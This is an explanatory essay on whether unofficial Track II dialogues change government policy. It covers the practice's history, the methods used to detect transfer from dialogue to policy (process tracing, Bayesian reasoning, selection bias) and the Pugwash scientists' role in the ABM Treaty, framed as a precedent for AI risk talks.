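# Do Track II Dialogues Change Official Policy? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Risk Talks

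## What Track II dialogues are and what counts as transfer

Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings between people from rival states or from opposite sides of a war. Scientists, academics, retired officers and former officials attend, and none of them speaks for a government. They discuss problems that official negotiators have not solved or cannot discuss, usually hoping that some of their ideas will become policy. Such groups met throughout the Cold War, and others have since brought together Indians and Pakistanis, Americans and Iranians, and Israelis and Palestinians. More recently, American and Chinese specialists have also met to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence, and their governments reached agreements on AI in 2024 and 2026. Researchers disagree about how much these meetings change what governments do.

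### The three tracks

Track I is official diplomacy between governments. The talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other powers were Track I because the participants negotiated on behalf of their states and took instructions from their governments.

No participant in a Track II dialogue speaks for a government. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, give the Pugwash meetings as an example. Soviet and American scientists met there with military and civilian analysts at the height of the Cold War to look for ways to make nuclear war less likely.

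Track 1.5 dialogues are semi-official meetings in which serving officials, usually in a personal capacity, join experts from outside government. According to a 2019 primer from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), they let officials try out a policy idea on their foreign counterparts before it enters the official process, and keep talking when Track I breaks down. During the war in Yemen, the UN envoy's office helped form a Technical Advisory Group of Yemeni women and consulted it during the rare rounds of negotiation. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) classes the group as Track 1.5, although the officials who consulted it worked for a mediator and not for either warring side.

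Real dialogues do not always fit these definitions neatly. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa doubts that any single definition could cover every case. The most useful question about a given meeting is who attended and in what capacity.

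An outside party, often a university centre, a research institute or a non-governmental organisation, usually convenes and moderates the meeting. The group is small, typically 15 to 20 people (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, *Track 2 Dialogues*, 2023). The costs are mostly airfares and hotels. Jones's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) names large foundations and some governments, including the Scandinavian ones and the United States, as the traditional funders. Because government money raises suspicion, Jones argues that conveners must refuse funding that comes with conditions and tell everyone who is paying. A convener who acts as somebody's agent, Jones warns, soon loses the participants' trust and cannot continue.

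The choice of participants involves a trade-off that practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. Retired senior officials know how a ministry works and can get a hearing from their former colleagues. But they also tend to think like those colleagues, and there are so few of them that the same people take part repeatedly. Outsiders may think more freely but find that no official knows or trusts them. Jones sees no solution to this dilemma, only a need to guard against the talks declining into an exchange of official positions.

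### Where the term and the practice came from

The State Department diplomat Joseph Montville improvised the term "Track II" in the autumn of 1980, when the Soviet army was in Afghanistan and cultural exchanges between Washington and Moscow had been cut off. He was attending a workshop on US–Soviet relations at Esalen, a retreat centre in California. Montville recalls in *Healing History in the Family of Abraham* that the organisers asked everyone to say why they had come, and he replied that his own work could be called track one diplomacy and theirs track two.

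The phrase reached print the following year in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article by Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They argued that Americans and Russians could usefully discuss many issues, including strategic arms limitation, at several levels. Their definition was hopeful, based on the assumption that people respond to goodwill and reason. By 1987 Montville had a more sober definition, which he reprints in *Track Two Diplomacy*. In it, Track II is no substitute for relations between governments. It helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the bargaining of a formal negotiation, and by educating public opinion so that leaders can take risks for peace more safely.

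Jones thinks the word "diplomacy" was probably a mistake, since it suggests that private citizens are negotiating. Officials have long disliked that idea. The US Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, wrote in a foreword to Jones's book that he had more than once told the State Department to inform a foreign government that Washington was not involved in a Track II initiative. He worried that the other side would mistake a private proposal for a change in the American position. He came to see more use in such dialogues after he left office.

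People held Track II dialogues before the term existed. One strand of the practice began with John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who taught at University College London. In December 1965 Burton brought representatives of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore to London for a week to discuss *Konfrontasi*, Indonesia's low-level armed campaign against the new Malaysian federation. A panel of academics joined them to help them analyse the conflict together, but was not supposed to propose terms. Burton called the method "controlled communication", and later writers call such meetings problem-solving workshops.

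The meetings continued until May 1966, by which time leaders of the three countries were in official talks to end the conflict. Mitchell, in an appreciative history of Burton's work, says there was strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the settlement. But General Suharto had taken effective power in March 1966 from President Sukarno, who had launched *Konfrontasi*, and that change of ruler could explain the settlement even without the workshop.

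The American social psychologist Herbert Kelman recounts in *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving* (2015) that he learned of Burton's method in the summer of 1966, when Burton visited the University of Michigan. That autumn, Kelman joined the panel for Burton's second workshop, on Cyprus. He took the method back to the United States and spent more than twenty years applying it to the Arab–Israeli conflict.

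Burton's design included a planned route back to government, which many later dialogues lack. Rouhana writes in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that its stated goal was to reach a solution and relay it to the decision makers who had chosen the participants. Rouhana finds that most later approaches leave their goals vague or undefined, and that few explain how the discussions should change the wider conflict.

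### What transfer is

Transfer is the movement of ideas, texts, information or people from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or negotiation. Scholars of peacemaking often use the word more broadly. *Transfer 2.0* (Çuhadar and Paffenholz, 2020) applies it to national dialogue conferences, consultations and peace commissions as well as workshops. The paper also distinguishes upward transfer, into official negotiations, from downward transfer, into public opinion and the wider conflict. When a dialogue changes government policy, that is upward transfer.

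Ideas are the content that participants mention most readily. An idea may be a concept, a policy option or a way of splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. Jones reports that people familiar with the earlier Track II meetings on Iran's nuclear programme could recognise ideas from them in the 2015 agreement, but he says the meetings probably did not cause it.

Texts are ideas written in a form that a government could sign or copy into its own documents. They include draft agreements, joint statements, glossaries and draft constitutions. The Geneva Accord of 2003, which prominent Israelis and Palestinians wrote without official standing, was a complete plan for a two-state settlement. Texts are the easiest content to trace, because anyone can compare their wording with that of the official document.

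Information is knowledge of the other side, such as what its leaders fear, which of their stated positions are firm, and what they might trade. It need not come with a proposal. When people close to South Africa's apartheid government met people from the banned African National Congress in Track II settings, much of what each side learned was whether the other contained anyone worth negotiating with.

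Transfer can happen through people, when a participant in the dialogue later joins a delegation or takes a government post. Several people who negotiated the Iran agreement or worked on it in the capitals had earlier attended Track II meetings on the subject. They already knew their opponents and their opponents' concerns.

These contents are often transferred together. A retired ambassador who hands a draft to a minister will probably also explain which clauses the other side fought over, and that explanation may be more useful than the draft. Transfer can also affect a negotiation without changing its result. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found that they did more for the process of negotiation, chiefly through what people learned, than for its outcome. It found successful transfer to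 the outcome only once.

### From the meeting room to policy

For a dialogue to change what a government does, five things have to happen in order:

1. The dialogue produces an output, such as a report, a glossary, a draft text or a joint statement.
2. The output reaches an official with authority over the matter.
3. The official considers it.
4. The government adopts it, in whole or in part.
5. The government carries it out.

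Conveners have most control over the early steps, when they can get a report written and send it to the right ministry. They can do this through what USIP calls transfer mechanisms: confidential briefings, memos and, less directly, speeches and newspaper articles. Çuhadar and Dayton, who compiled an inventory of 79 Israeli–Palestinian initiatives from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed many of the organisers, found little strategic planning about how to get results into the political process. Getting officials to consider the ideas is harder, since they are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy and of losing control of an issue. This is easier when participants become officials, because they can then consider the ideas themselves.

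Uptake occurs at adoption, when an official decision, position or text uses something a dialogue produced. Showing that the government would not have done the same thing anyway requires separate evidence. A government may also adopt a measure and then not carry it out.

A Track II proposal can reach the cabinet and still not change policy, as an invented case illustrates. Two neighbouring states, Norland and Sudria, both send submarines through a strait that each claims. Over two years, retired admirals and maritime lawyers from both countries meet four times with funding from a foundation. They draft a two-page agreement under which each navy would give 48 hours' notice of submerged exercises. One of the admirals takes the draft to Norland's deputy defence minister, a former subordinate, who asks the naval staff to assess it. The staff recommend it with two small changes, and it goes to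 the cabinet. The foreign minister objects that giving Sudria notice would imply that Sudria has rights in the strait. With an election five months away, the cabinet drops the matter.

Nothing was wrong with the draft, and more drafting would not have helped. A historian would find no trace of the dialogue in Norland's published decisions. The admiral might truthfully tell an interviewer that the dialogue succeeded, since a deputy minister had read the text and the navy had endorsed it. They would disagree about which step to count as transfer.

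Officials could also revive the draft. If two submarines collide three years later and a new government wants a quick remedy, the naval staff will already have one on file. Such a moment is a political opening, a period when leaders want a new policy and will consider outside proposals. Jones observes that Track II ideas have the most influence at these rare moments. He adds that dialogues help to create them by showing that other approaches are possible and by building a group of credible people who favour them. This second claim may be true, but it is much harder to check.

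Sometimes there is no official process to take up a dialogue's output. Paffenholz and Hashem studied the Yemeni and Syrian peace efforts, where formal talks had largely stalled, and found that attempts at transfer had mostly failed. They drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants involved in those efforts. One person who worked on Syria told them, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

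### Changes in attitudes and in public opinion

A dialogue can do a lot of good without influencing official policy. Seeds of Peace runs a summer camp where young Israelis and Palestinians, and young Indians and Pakistanis, get to know one another. The camp succeeds if they go home as friends, even if no minister hears about it. Montville came to regard public opinion as the most neglected part of the Track II idea and the most promising for lasting peace.

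Evaluations of dialogues often focus more on relationships between participants than on policy. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded dialogue projects, in which more than half focused mainly on relationships and a little over 30 percent aimed to produce proposals for official use. They also report that reviews of research on dialogues between groups found a heavy emphasis on what happened to the participants. De Vries and Maoz note in *Tracking for peace* that researchers have rarely examined the political effect of Israeli–Palestinian Track II meetings. Their own study approaches it through the thoughts, feelings and experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants.

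This is partly because an evaluator can easily hand out a questionnaire on the last afternoon of a workshop, whereas a cabinet decision may come years later and behind closed doors. Rouhana distinguishes a workshop's effects on its participants from its effects on the conflict, and complains that practitioners seldom explain how the first should lead to the second. He also warns that those involved tend to overestimate their impact. If 90 percent of participants said in a survey that they now understood the other side better, that would be evidence about the participants, but it wouldn't show whether any official with authority ever heard from them.

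### Confidentiality

Most Track II meetings have a rule against attributing remarks. The best known is the Chatham House Rule, which the London institute Chatham House formally adopted in 1927, according to its *Our history*. As published by Chatham House, the rule lets participants use the information they receive but not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation, or who else was there. Some dialogues also keep their existence secret. The earliest contacts between influential Israelis and Palestinians took place when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

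The rule works because it lets participants report an idea without saying who raised it. A retired general can say that his country might live with fewer missiles, and the general across the table can report this at home as something worth exploring. Neither has to worry about being named in the press or having to explain himself to former colleagues. Without that protection, many participants would just repeat their government's position, which the other side already knows.

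The same separation leaves little evidence of transfer. A memo that says "some participants suggested" gives an official a usable idea but gives a later researcher almost nothing. If the idea appears in a negotiating position two years later, the file may contain no record of where it came from, and the people who know have promised not to say. The separation also complicates transfer itself, a difficulty Chataway (2002) studied in *The Problem of Transfer from Confidential Interactive Problem-Solving*. When Paffenholz and Hashem asked practitioners for examples of successful transfer in Yemen and Syria, most of the answers gave little detail. The researchers could not tell whether the interviewees were protecting confidences or had only a vague idea of how transfer was supposed to happen.

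## How researchers test whether a dialogue changed policy

To attribute a policy to a dialogue, a researcher has to show that the policy would have been different, or would have come later, without it. Confidentiality makes this harder, but even a researcher with access to every file could only estimate what the government would have done if the group had never met.

In a hypothetical case, a dialogue on border security publishes a report, and ten of its recommendations become official policy over the next three years. The convener truthfully reports this to the funders. A researcher then finds that the ministry had listed six of the ten in an internal plan, with money set aside, before the group first met. The government would have adopted those six anyway, so only four count as effects of the dialogue. If two of the six came into force a year early because the group had already worked out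 the details, the dialogue also affected their timing, though this is a smaller effect than causing their adoption.

The researcher in this example has the internal plan. More often, researchers have only indirect evidence of what would have happened without the dialogue, such as a minister's speech from before it began, or a similar government that took the same step with no dialogue.

### What the people involved report

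Organisers are the easiest sources to find, and they know who attended, what the group wrote and which officials received it, but they also need the next grant. Carstarphen and Shapiro (2016), in *USIP Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer*, reviewed 105 dialogue projects that USIP had funded and found "overclaiming". Some project leaders, competing for money, seemed to promise changes that they could not produce with the time and resources they had. Measured against their own goals, these projects then looked like failures beside projects that had promised less.

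Even a scrupulous organiser or participant usually cannot see what happens to a dialogue's output after it is handed over. One Syrian told Paffenholz and Hashem about a group of experts that met twice. The UN envoy passed the group's anonymised conclusions to the government and opposition delegations. The interviewee guessed that the government had "binned" them and that the opposition might have used some, but had no information on either. This account is good evidence that the conclusions reached the delegations, but no evidence of what the delegations did with them.

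Surveys of participants measure their views rather than changes in policy. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), the report of a Princeton policy workshop on the Middle East, proposed asking participants to fill in a short questionnaire about their views of the conflict before, during and after a dialogue. The report contains only the blank form, though people sometimes describe this as a survey of Track II. Its conclusions about dialogues are based on interviews with 80 organisers and participants.

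A before-and-after survey can detect a change in attitudes, and random assignment makes the evidence stronger. Fisher and colleagues call randomised controlled experiments the preferred way to assess changes in individuals, though researchers have made limited use of them. They cite Scacco and Warren, who found that contact between religious groups in conflict did little to reduce prejudice but did reduce discriminatory behaviour in mixed classrooms. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on governments, because researchers can't randomly assign some nuclear rivals to hold a dialogue and others to go without one.

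Testimony from officials is better evidence than either, provided they took part in the decision. They can say whether anyone mentioned the dialogue and whether its paper was considered. But they may have reasons to distort their accounts. A minister may want sole credit for the idea, and a retired negotiator who now attends Track II meetings may overstate their influence. The most convincing witness is an official with no tie to the dialogue who remembers something specific, such as a change to a particular clause. General praise for a "useful" exchange is almost no evidence of influence.

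Public remarks by officials are easier to count. One of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees said that an organisation could track its influence through the UN envoy's briefings to the Security Council. The Women's Advisory Board, a group of Syrian women who advise the envoy's office, did very well by that measure, because the envoy mentioned it in every statement to the Council in 2021. But an envoy has good reason to mention such a board whether or not its advice changed anything, and the talks had still produced no settlement.

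Anonymity makes all this testimony harder to weigh. Most of the people Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed asked not to be named, so the researchers could not say how many were officials and how many were organisers, funders or participants in the dialogues. Readers who would trust a diplomat's account of transfer more than a convener's can't tell which they are reading.

### Matching texts and reading files

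Comparing documents avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on memory. Allen and colleagues compared the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, which preceded the full agreement of 2015, with proposals by American participants in Track II talks with Iran. The proposals came from two magazine articles by Thomas Pickering, William Luers and Jim Walsh, published in March 2008 and August 2013, and from an April 2013 report by the Iran Project, an American non-governmental group.

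Several terms of the November interim agreement closely match the earlier proposals. The April report proposed that Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.5 to 5 percent and that the United States commit to no new sanctions. The interim agreement set a limit of 5 percent and ruled out new nuclear-related sanctions. In August, Pickering and his co-authors suggested a trial period in which each side would keep to an initial deal, and the interim agreement had a renewable six-month term. Allen and colleagues conclude that the dialogues led to ideas that formed the groundwork for the agreement.

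The comparison supports a weaker claim. All four texts include the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities. But the UN Security Council had been calling on Iran to ratify it since 2006, so its presence is weak evidence of Track II influence. A fair test also has to count the proposals that were not adopted. The proposal in the 2008 article would have barred Iran from any work on nuclear fuel at home outside a multilateral arrangement, and no such arrangement appears among the main terms that Allen and colleagues list for the 2013 agreement.

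Researchers also have to work out which way the influence ran. The two 2013 documents came out only months before the agreement, and Pickering was one of several participants with close ties to the Obama administration. Researchers can't tell from the texts whether he and his colleagues gave officials the idea of a trial period or wrote down what officials were already considering.

A match is stronger evidence when the wording is unusual. If an agreement repeats a dialogue's peculiar definition, or a deadline of 37 days that nobody else had proposed, coincidence is hard to believe, whereas a shared call for "greater transparency" proves nothing. Evidence that someone gave the text to officials also strengthens the case. Paffenholz and Hashem report that a Security Council statement on Syria in August 2015 used language on women's participation that women leaders had provided. This is a well-supported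 case of uptake, although by the Council rather than the parties to the war. The lack of a match is only weak evidence against influence, since government lawyers rewrite almost everything.

Archives are the best source for establishing the direction of influence. A dated letter, a minister's marginal note or a series of drafts can show when an idea reached officials and what they did with it. Files also contain rejections, which organisers' accounts tend to leave out. But governments commonly keep papers on security negotiations closed for decades, and one side may never open its files even if the other does. Confidential talks may also leave no trace in the files, so a dialogue's absence from the archives doesn't prove that it had no effect.

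### Process tracing

Process tracing uses documents, dates and testimony to test whether a dialogue changed policy in a single case. Researchers follow each step from the dialogue's output to the government's decision. At each step, they ask what evidence they would expect to find if the dialogue mattered, and what they would expect if something else explains the policy.

In the earlier invented example, retired admirals from neighbouring Norland and Sudria draft an agreement on 48 hours' notice of submerged exercises. Two of the countries' submarines then collide, and six months later the governments sign an agreement to give each other notice. The admirals claim credit, but the obvious rival explanation is that any two navies would agree to something like this after a collision.

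Some evidence can disprove the admirals' claim but can't prove it. If Norland's officials finished their text before the admirals' draft reached the ministry, the admirals did not supply it. Methodologists call this check on timing a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive, though many false claims pass too. Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, would nearly prove the claim, though its absence would do little to weaken it. An example would be the naval staff's working copy, if it turned out to be the admirals' two pages with corrections in ink.

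Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much each piece of evidence is worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the researcher starts with even odds that officials worked from the admirals' draft. The signed agreement requires 48 hours' notice. The chance of that is 90 percent if officials used the draft, but perhaps 30 percent if they started from nothing, since 48 hours is a natural choice. The ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1. The agreement also repeats the admirals' unusual definition of a "submerged exercise". The researcher puts the chance of that at 60 percent if officials used the draft and 2 percent if they did not, a ratio of 30. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are now 90 to 1.

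These numbers are invented, and in a real case researchers would have to judge them. The arithmetic is useful mainly because to do it, researchers must estimate how likely the evidence would be if the dialogue had made no difference, which organisers rarely consider in their accounts.

The odds of 90 to 1 apply only to whether officials used the admirals' text, which they almost certainly did. Without it, they would probably still have written a similar agreement after the collision, perhaps a few months later and with a more sensible definition. On this evidence, the collision led to the policy, and the dialogue affected its speed and wording.

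Carstarphen and Shapiro used a related but looser technique, contribution analysis, in their fieldwork. They asked people what had changed since a project ended, worked backward to how the project might have contributed, and asked which outside events had also mattered. Where possible, they checked the answers with independent local experts. Some practitioners doubt that anyone can trace influence this way. One of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees pointed out that ideas go through many versions and asked "how, at the end, could you say that this happened because of track two".

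### Comparing cases

A traced case can show that transfer happened once, but researchers compare several cases to learn when it tends to happen. The best-known collection is Fisher's *Paving the Way* (2005), whose case studies run from the conflict between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s to the one between Peru and Ecuador. Fisher compared the cases to find conditions that help transfer, including the type of conflict, its stage, the balance of power between the parties and their cultures.

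Fisher's book presents its cases as the strongest available evidence of successful transfer. It is therefore useful for understanding how transfer works, but it is poor evidence of how often transfer happens and can't establish which conditions matter. If every successful dialogue had well-connected participants, for example, their connections would look like a cause of success even if participants in failed dialogues were just as well connected. Fisher also recruited contributors who knew the method firsthand but had a stake in it, including Kelman, who ran workshops, and Harold Saunders, who led a long dialogue in Tajikistan.

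Some of the successes are also debatable. One is John Burton's London workshop on the Indonesia–Malaysia conflict, because Suharto's rise to power could account for the settlement.

Comparisons that include failures are more informative. Çuhadar's study of four initiatives on water and Jerusalem is one example, and Dalia Dassa Kaye's comparison of arms-control workshops in the Middle East and South Asia also covers dialogues with few visible results. But the number of cases is small. With four cases and a dozen possible explanations, several explanations will usually fit equally well.

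### Which dialogues become known

Researchers can only study dialogues they have heard of, and they are more likely to hear of successful ones. Organisers have more reason to write up a dialogue that seems to have influenced a treaty than one whose report a ministry ignored.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the apparent success rate. Out of 100 dialogues, 10 achieve transfer. Of the 10 successes, 80 percent become publicly known, which makes 8. Of the 90 failures, 10 percent become known, which makes 9. A researcher who finds all 17 known cases will calculate a success rate of 47 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

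The general rule is simple in terms of odds:

odds of success among known cases = true odds × (share of successes that become known ÷ share of failures that become known)

In the example, the true odds of success are 1 to 9. Successes are eight times as likely to become known, so the observed odds are 8 to 9. A researcher who knew that ratio could correct the bias by dividing the observed odds by eight, but nobody knows the ratio for real dialogues. Collecting more published cases doesn't help if successes are still more likely to become known by the same ratio.

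The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A government that has used an idea from private talks with an enemy may want to hide the fact, while the organisers of a dialogue that led nowhere can safely publish its proceedings. If the public record included only 2 of the 10 successes and 45 of the 90 failures from the same 100 dialogues, the apparent success rate would be about 4 percent. This could happen where contact with the other side is a political scandal or a crime. The first kind of bias seems more likely in the academic literature, because organisers and their colleagues have written so much of it, but that is a guess about people's motives.

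Evaluations can also miss influence that takes years to appear. Most of the projects that Carstarphen and Shapiro studied lasted 12 to 18 months, so their final reports could not record a policy that changed five years later. About a tenth of the projects with mid-level or senior participants relied heavily on books and articles to spread their ideas, and Carstarphen and Shapiro found it hard to tell whether these had any effect, given the time lag. They also quote an earlier study's warning that some dialogues look successful at first but "ultimately lead to nothing".

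### Studies of large numbers of dialogues

Researchers can avoid this bias by starting from a list compiled without regard to success and examining every case on it. Carstarphen and Shapiro came closest to doing this. They began with 249 grants that USIP staff had found by keyword search and narrowed these to 105 grants for dialogue projects carried out between 1992 and 2015. Their team coded more than 600 reports from the files and interviewed 129 people about 23 of the projects, in Colombia, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories.

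The researchers sorted the projects by the level at which each one worked. "Bottom-up" projects began with grassroots participants, "middle-out" projects with mid-level figures such as academics and religious leaders, and "top-down" projects with political, military and government leaders. They then recorded what kind of impact, if any, each project had beyond its participants.

| Approach | Projects | Impact on individuals | Impact on relationships | Impact on structures |
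|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 48 | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| Middle-out | 37 | 27% | 49% | 46% |
| Top-down | 20 | 15% | 20% | 60% |

The bottom right-hand figure of 60 percent is not a success rate for high-level dialogues, because a structural impact could be a change in institutions or social norms as well as in policy. In the bottom-up projects, the structural impact was mostly local, such as a new police practice. Some participants in the top-down projects attended in an official capacity, which takes those projects outside Track II. The figure also represents only 12 of 20 projects. If the 20 were a random sample of such projects, chance alone would leave a plausible range of roughly 39 to 78 percent.

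The quality of the data is a bigger worry. Few projects had independent evaluations, so most of the information came from their own leaders and participants. Most projects also had no baseline and no estimate of what would have happened without them. Agreement between the coders was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Carstarphen and Shapiro call relatively low but acceptable. They acknowledge that the files severely limited what they could say about actual transfer.

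Carstarphen and Shapiro found that project leaders could name many more impacts in interviews than they had put in their written reports, so the projects that the researchers visited are over-represented among the successes. The measured success rate therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers look for impacts. This might also explain why newer projects scored higher than older ones. Carstarphen and Shapiro suggest that practitioners had learned to do the work better, but the files on older projects were also thinner.

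The study also found that projects that tried to spread their results through more methods, such as policy advocacy, media work and training, more often reported structural impacts. Using more methods may increase impact, but it is equally possible that strong organisations with good contacts use more methods and would have had more influence anyway.

Böhmelt (2010) compared official and unofficial mediation statistically in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*. The data include 345 instances of Track II diplomacy in 70 conflicts, according to Allen and colleagues. He found that official efforts tended to be the most effective, which he attributed to their greater leverage and resources, and that official and unofficial efforts together can be more effective than either alone. Allen and colleagues leave out the "can" when they report the second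 result, which makes it sound more certain than it is.

Böhmelt had to deal with the fact that conflicts with mediation are not a random selection. Mediators tend to go to the harder ones, and a simple comparison might therefore make good mediators look ineffective. He used a selection model of the type developed by the economist James Heckman. In its standard form, a first equation estimates how likely each conflict is to receive mediation, from its measured features *w*. A second equation estimates the outcome *y* from another set of features *x*, which can include the type of mediator. For the conflicts that did receive mediation, the expected outcome is

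E(*y*) = *xβ* + *ρσλ*(*wγ*)

Here *β* measures the effects of interest, and *γ* measures how much each feature affects the chance of mediation. The last term is the correction. In it, *λ* is large for conflicts that were unlikely to receive mediation but did. *σ* measures the spread of the unexplained part of the outcome, and *ρ* measures how far unmeasured causes of mediation also affect the outcome. If *ρ* is zero, the correction disappears and the simple comparison was sound.

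This deals with which conflicts get mediation, but it doesn't by itself explain why some of them attract both official and unofficial mediators. The two tracks may help each other, or both kinds of mediator may be drawn to conflicts that are ready to end. More importantly, Böhmelt measured whether mediation was effective, not whether ideas moved from one track to the other. A dialogue could take place during a successful peace process and contribute nothing, or it could supply half the text of a negotiation that then collapsed. A statistical study of mediation is also of little use for judging meetings where scientists discuss missile defence or AI without mediating a conflict.

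The evidence review by Fisher and colleagues covers more studies than any other, but it is a qualitative synthesis, so they looked for common themes and did not calculate an average effect. Most of the research they found on transfer consists of single case studies. They confined the review to violent conflicts between identity groups, so it is an uncertain guide to talks between nuclear powers. Two of the three reviewers, Fisher and Çuhadar, had written some of the comparisons they reviewed.

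None of these studies measures how often transfer occurred across a defined population of dialogues. Carstarphen and Shapiro had a reasonably well-defined population but measured a much broader kind of impact. Böhmelt studied many cases but measured a different outcome. Fisher's book examines transfer but includes only successful cases.

A basic obstacle is that nobody has a full list of dialogues, and even the spending on them is hard to count. Allen and colleagues estimated that ten American funders spent between $1.2 million and $3.9 million on Track II in an average year between 2002 and 2011. The range is wide because there is no agreement on what counts as Track II and because many organisers don't disclose their spending.

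A convincing study would have to list dialogues when they begin, before anyone knows how they will turn out. It would also have to define transfer in advance, follow every case for perhaps ten years, and compare the cases with similar disputes that had no dialogue. Independent researchers would need confidential access to officials on both sides. Researchers have long asked for parts of this. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) included a call for methods to test the impact of unofficial intervention, and Allen and colleagues urged funders in 2013 to require independent evaluators and pay for a large comparative study. In August 2025, Baggerman, Cuhadar and Wall were still calling for robust evidence that dialogue works in *Monitoring Dialogue in Conflict-Affected Contexts*.

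Not knowing how often dialogues change policy also weakens studies of single cases. Applying Bayes' rule requires starting odds, and the natural choice would be the share of similar dialogues that have changed policy. Without that figure, a researcher who starts at even odds and one who starts at 1 in 50 can read the same documents and reach different conclusions, unless the documents provide very strong evidence.

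## Scientists who advised leaders: Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best-known case in which unofficial dialogue may have changed a government's policy. Some scientists who now meet to discuss AI risks see such Cold War contacts as a precedent. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against each other's nuclear missiles, an idea the Soviet premier had rejected five years earlier. In the usual account, American scientists convinced Soviet scientists that missile defence was dangerous, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders.

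This route depends on trust. A leader who hears a technical argument from a rival government has good reason to suspect a trick, and usually can't check the physics. The same argument is more believable from one of the leader's own senior scientists, who has checked it and has nothing to gain from weakening the country. The scientist can make the argument without passing on any text, so comparing documents reveals little. Researchers have to find out who changed their minds, when, and which officials they then spoke to.

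### Pugwash and its Soviet members

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued ever since, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, its first secretary general.

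Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, describe how carefully the organisers planned these meetings. Participants came by invitation only and read the papers in advance. The organisers promised that nobody would attribute remarks, set aside small rooms for private talks, and arranged banquets and concerts for the evenings.

Western organisers such as Rotblat were political outsiders whom officials in Washington and London often distrusted, while the leading Soviet members belonged to their country's scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. The Soviet state chose them for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western organisers knew this and saw it as an advantage, because what they told a Soviet academician might well reach his government.

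When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy. The conferences also led to smaller meetings, including those of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised on the American side. By the mid-1960s, some of the scientists had known one another for years.

### Why missile defence can feed an arms race

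The argument against missile defence starts from deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if the other could still destroy it in reply. Suppose that country A thinks it needs to be able to land 200 warheads on country B to deter an attack. B then builds 100 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead with probability *p*. To land 200 warheads, A now needs

200 + 100*p*

A's planners don't know *p*, so they assume the worst, that every interceptor will work, and build another 100 warheads. If the interceptors work only 30 percent of the time, 270 of A's 300 warheads will get through, and B will be in more danger than before it paid for a defence. B's planners, now facing 300 warheads, may ask for more interceptors, and A will respond again. If a warhead costs less than an interceptor, A can keep this up longer than B.

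Defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose B keeps 100 of its 300 warheads on submarines that A cannot find. If A has no defences, B can reply to a surprise attack with those 100. If A has 100 reliable interceptors, it could destroy B's land-based missiles and then intercept the 100 submarine warheads, even though it could not stop all 300 at once. This gives A some reason to strike first and B some reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

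These ideas were unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists. In the early 1960s, the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an incentive to strike first would not have seemed like a problem to its planners. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that Soviet participants did not accept the logic of deterrence at first and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

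### From Udaipur to the treaty

At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical. He attended further informal meetings with Americans later that year, and two American scientists who saw him before and after thought these meetings had made him more sympathetic.

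Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) credits him and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government to accept a treaty. The Americans had worked out the argument before they took it to Pugwash. The dialogue let them share it and gave them enough time with the same people to answer their objections.

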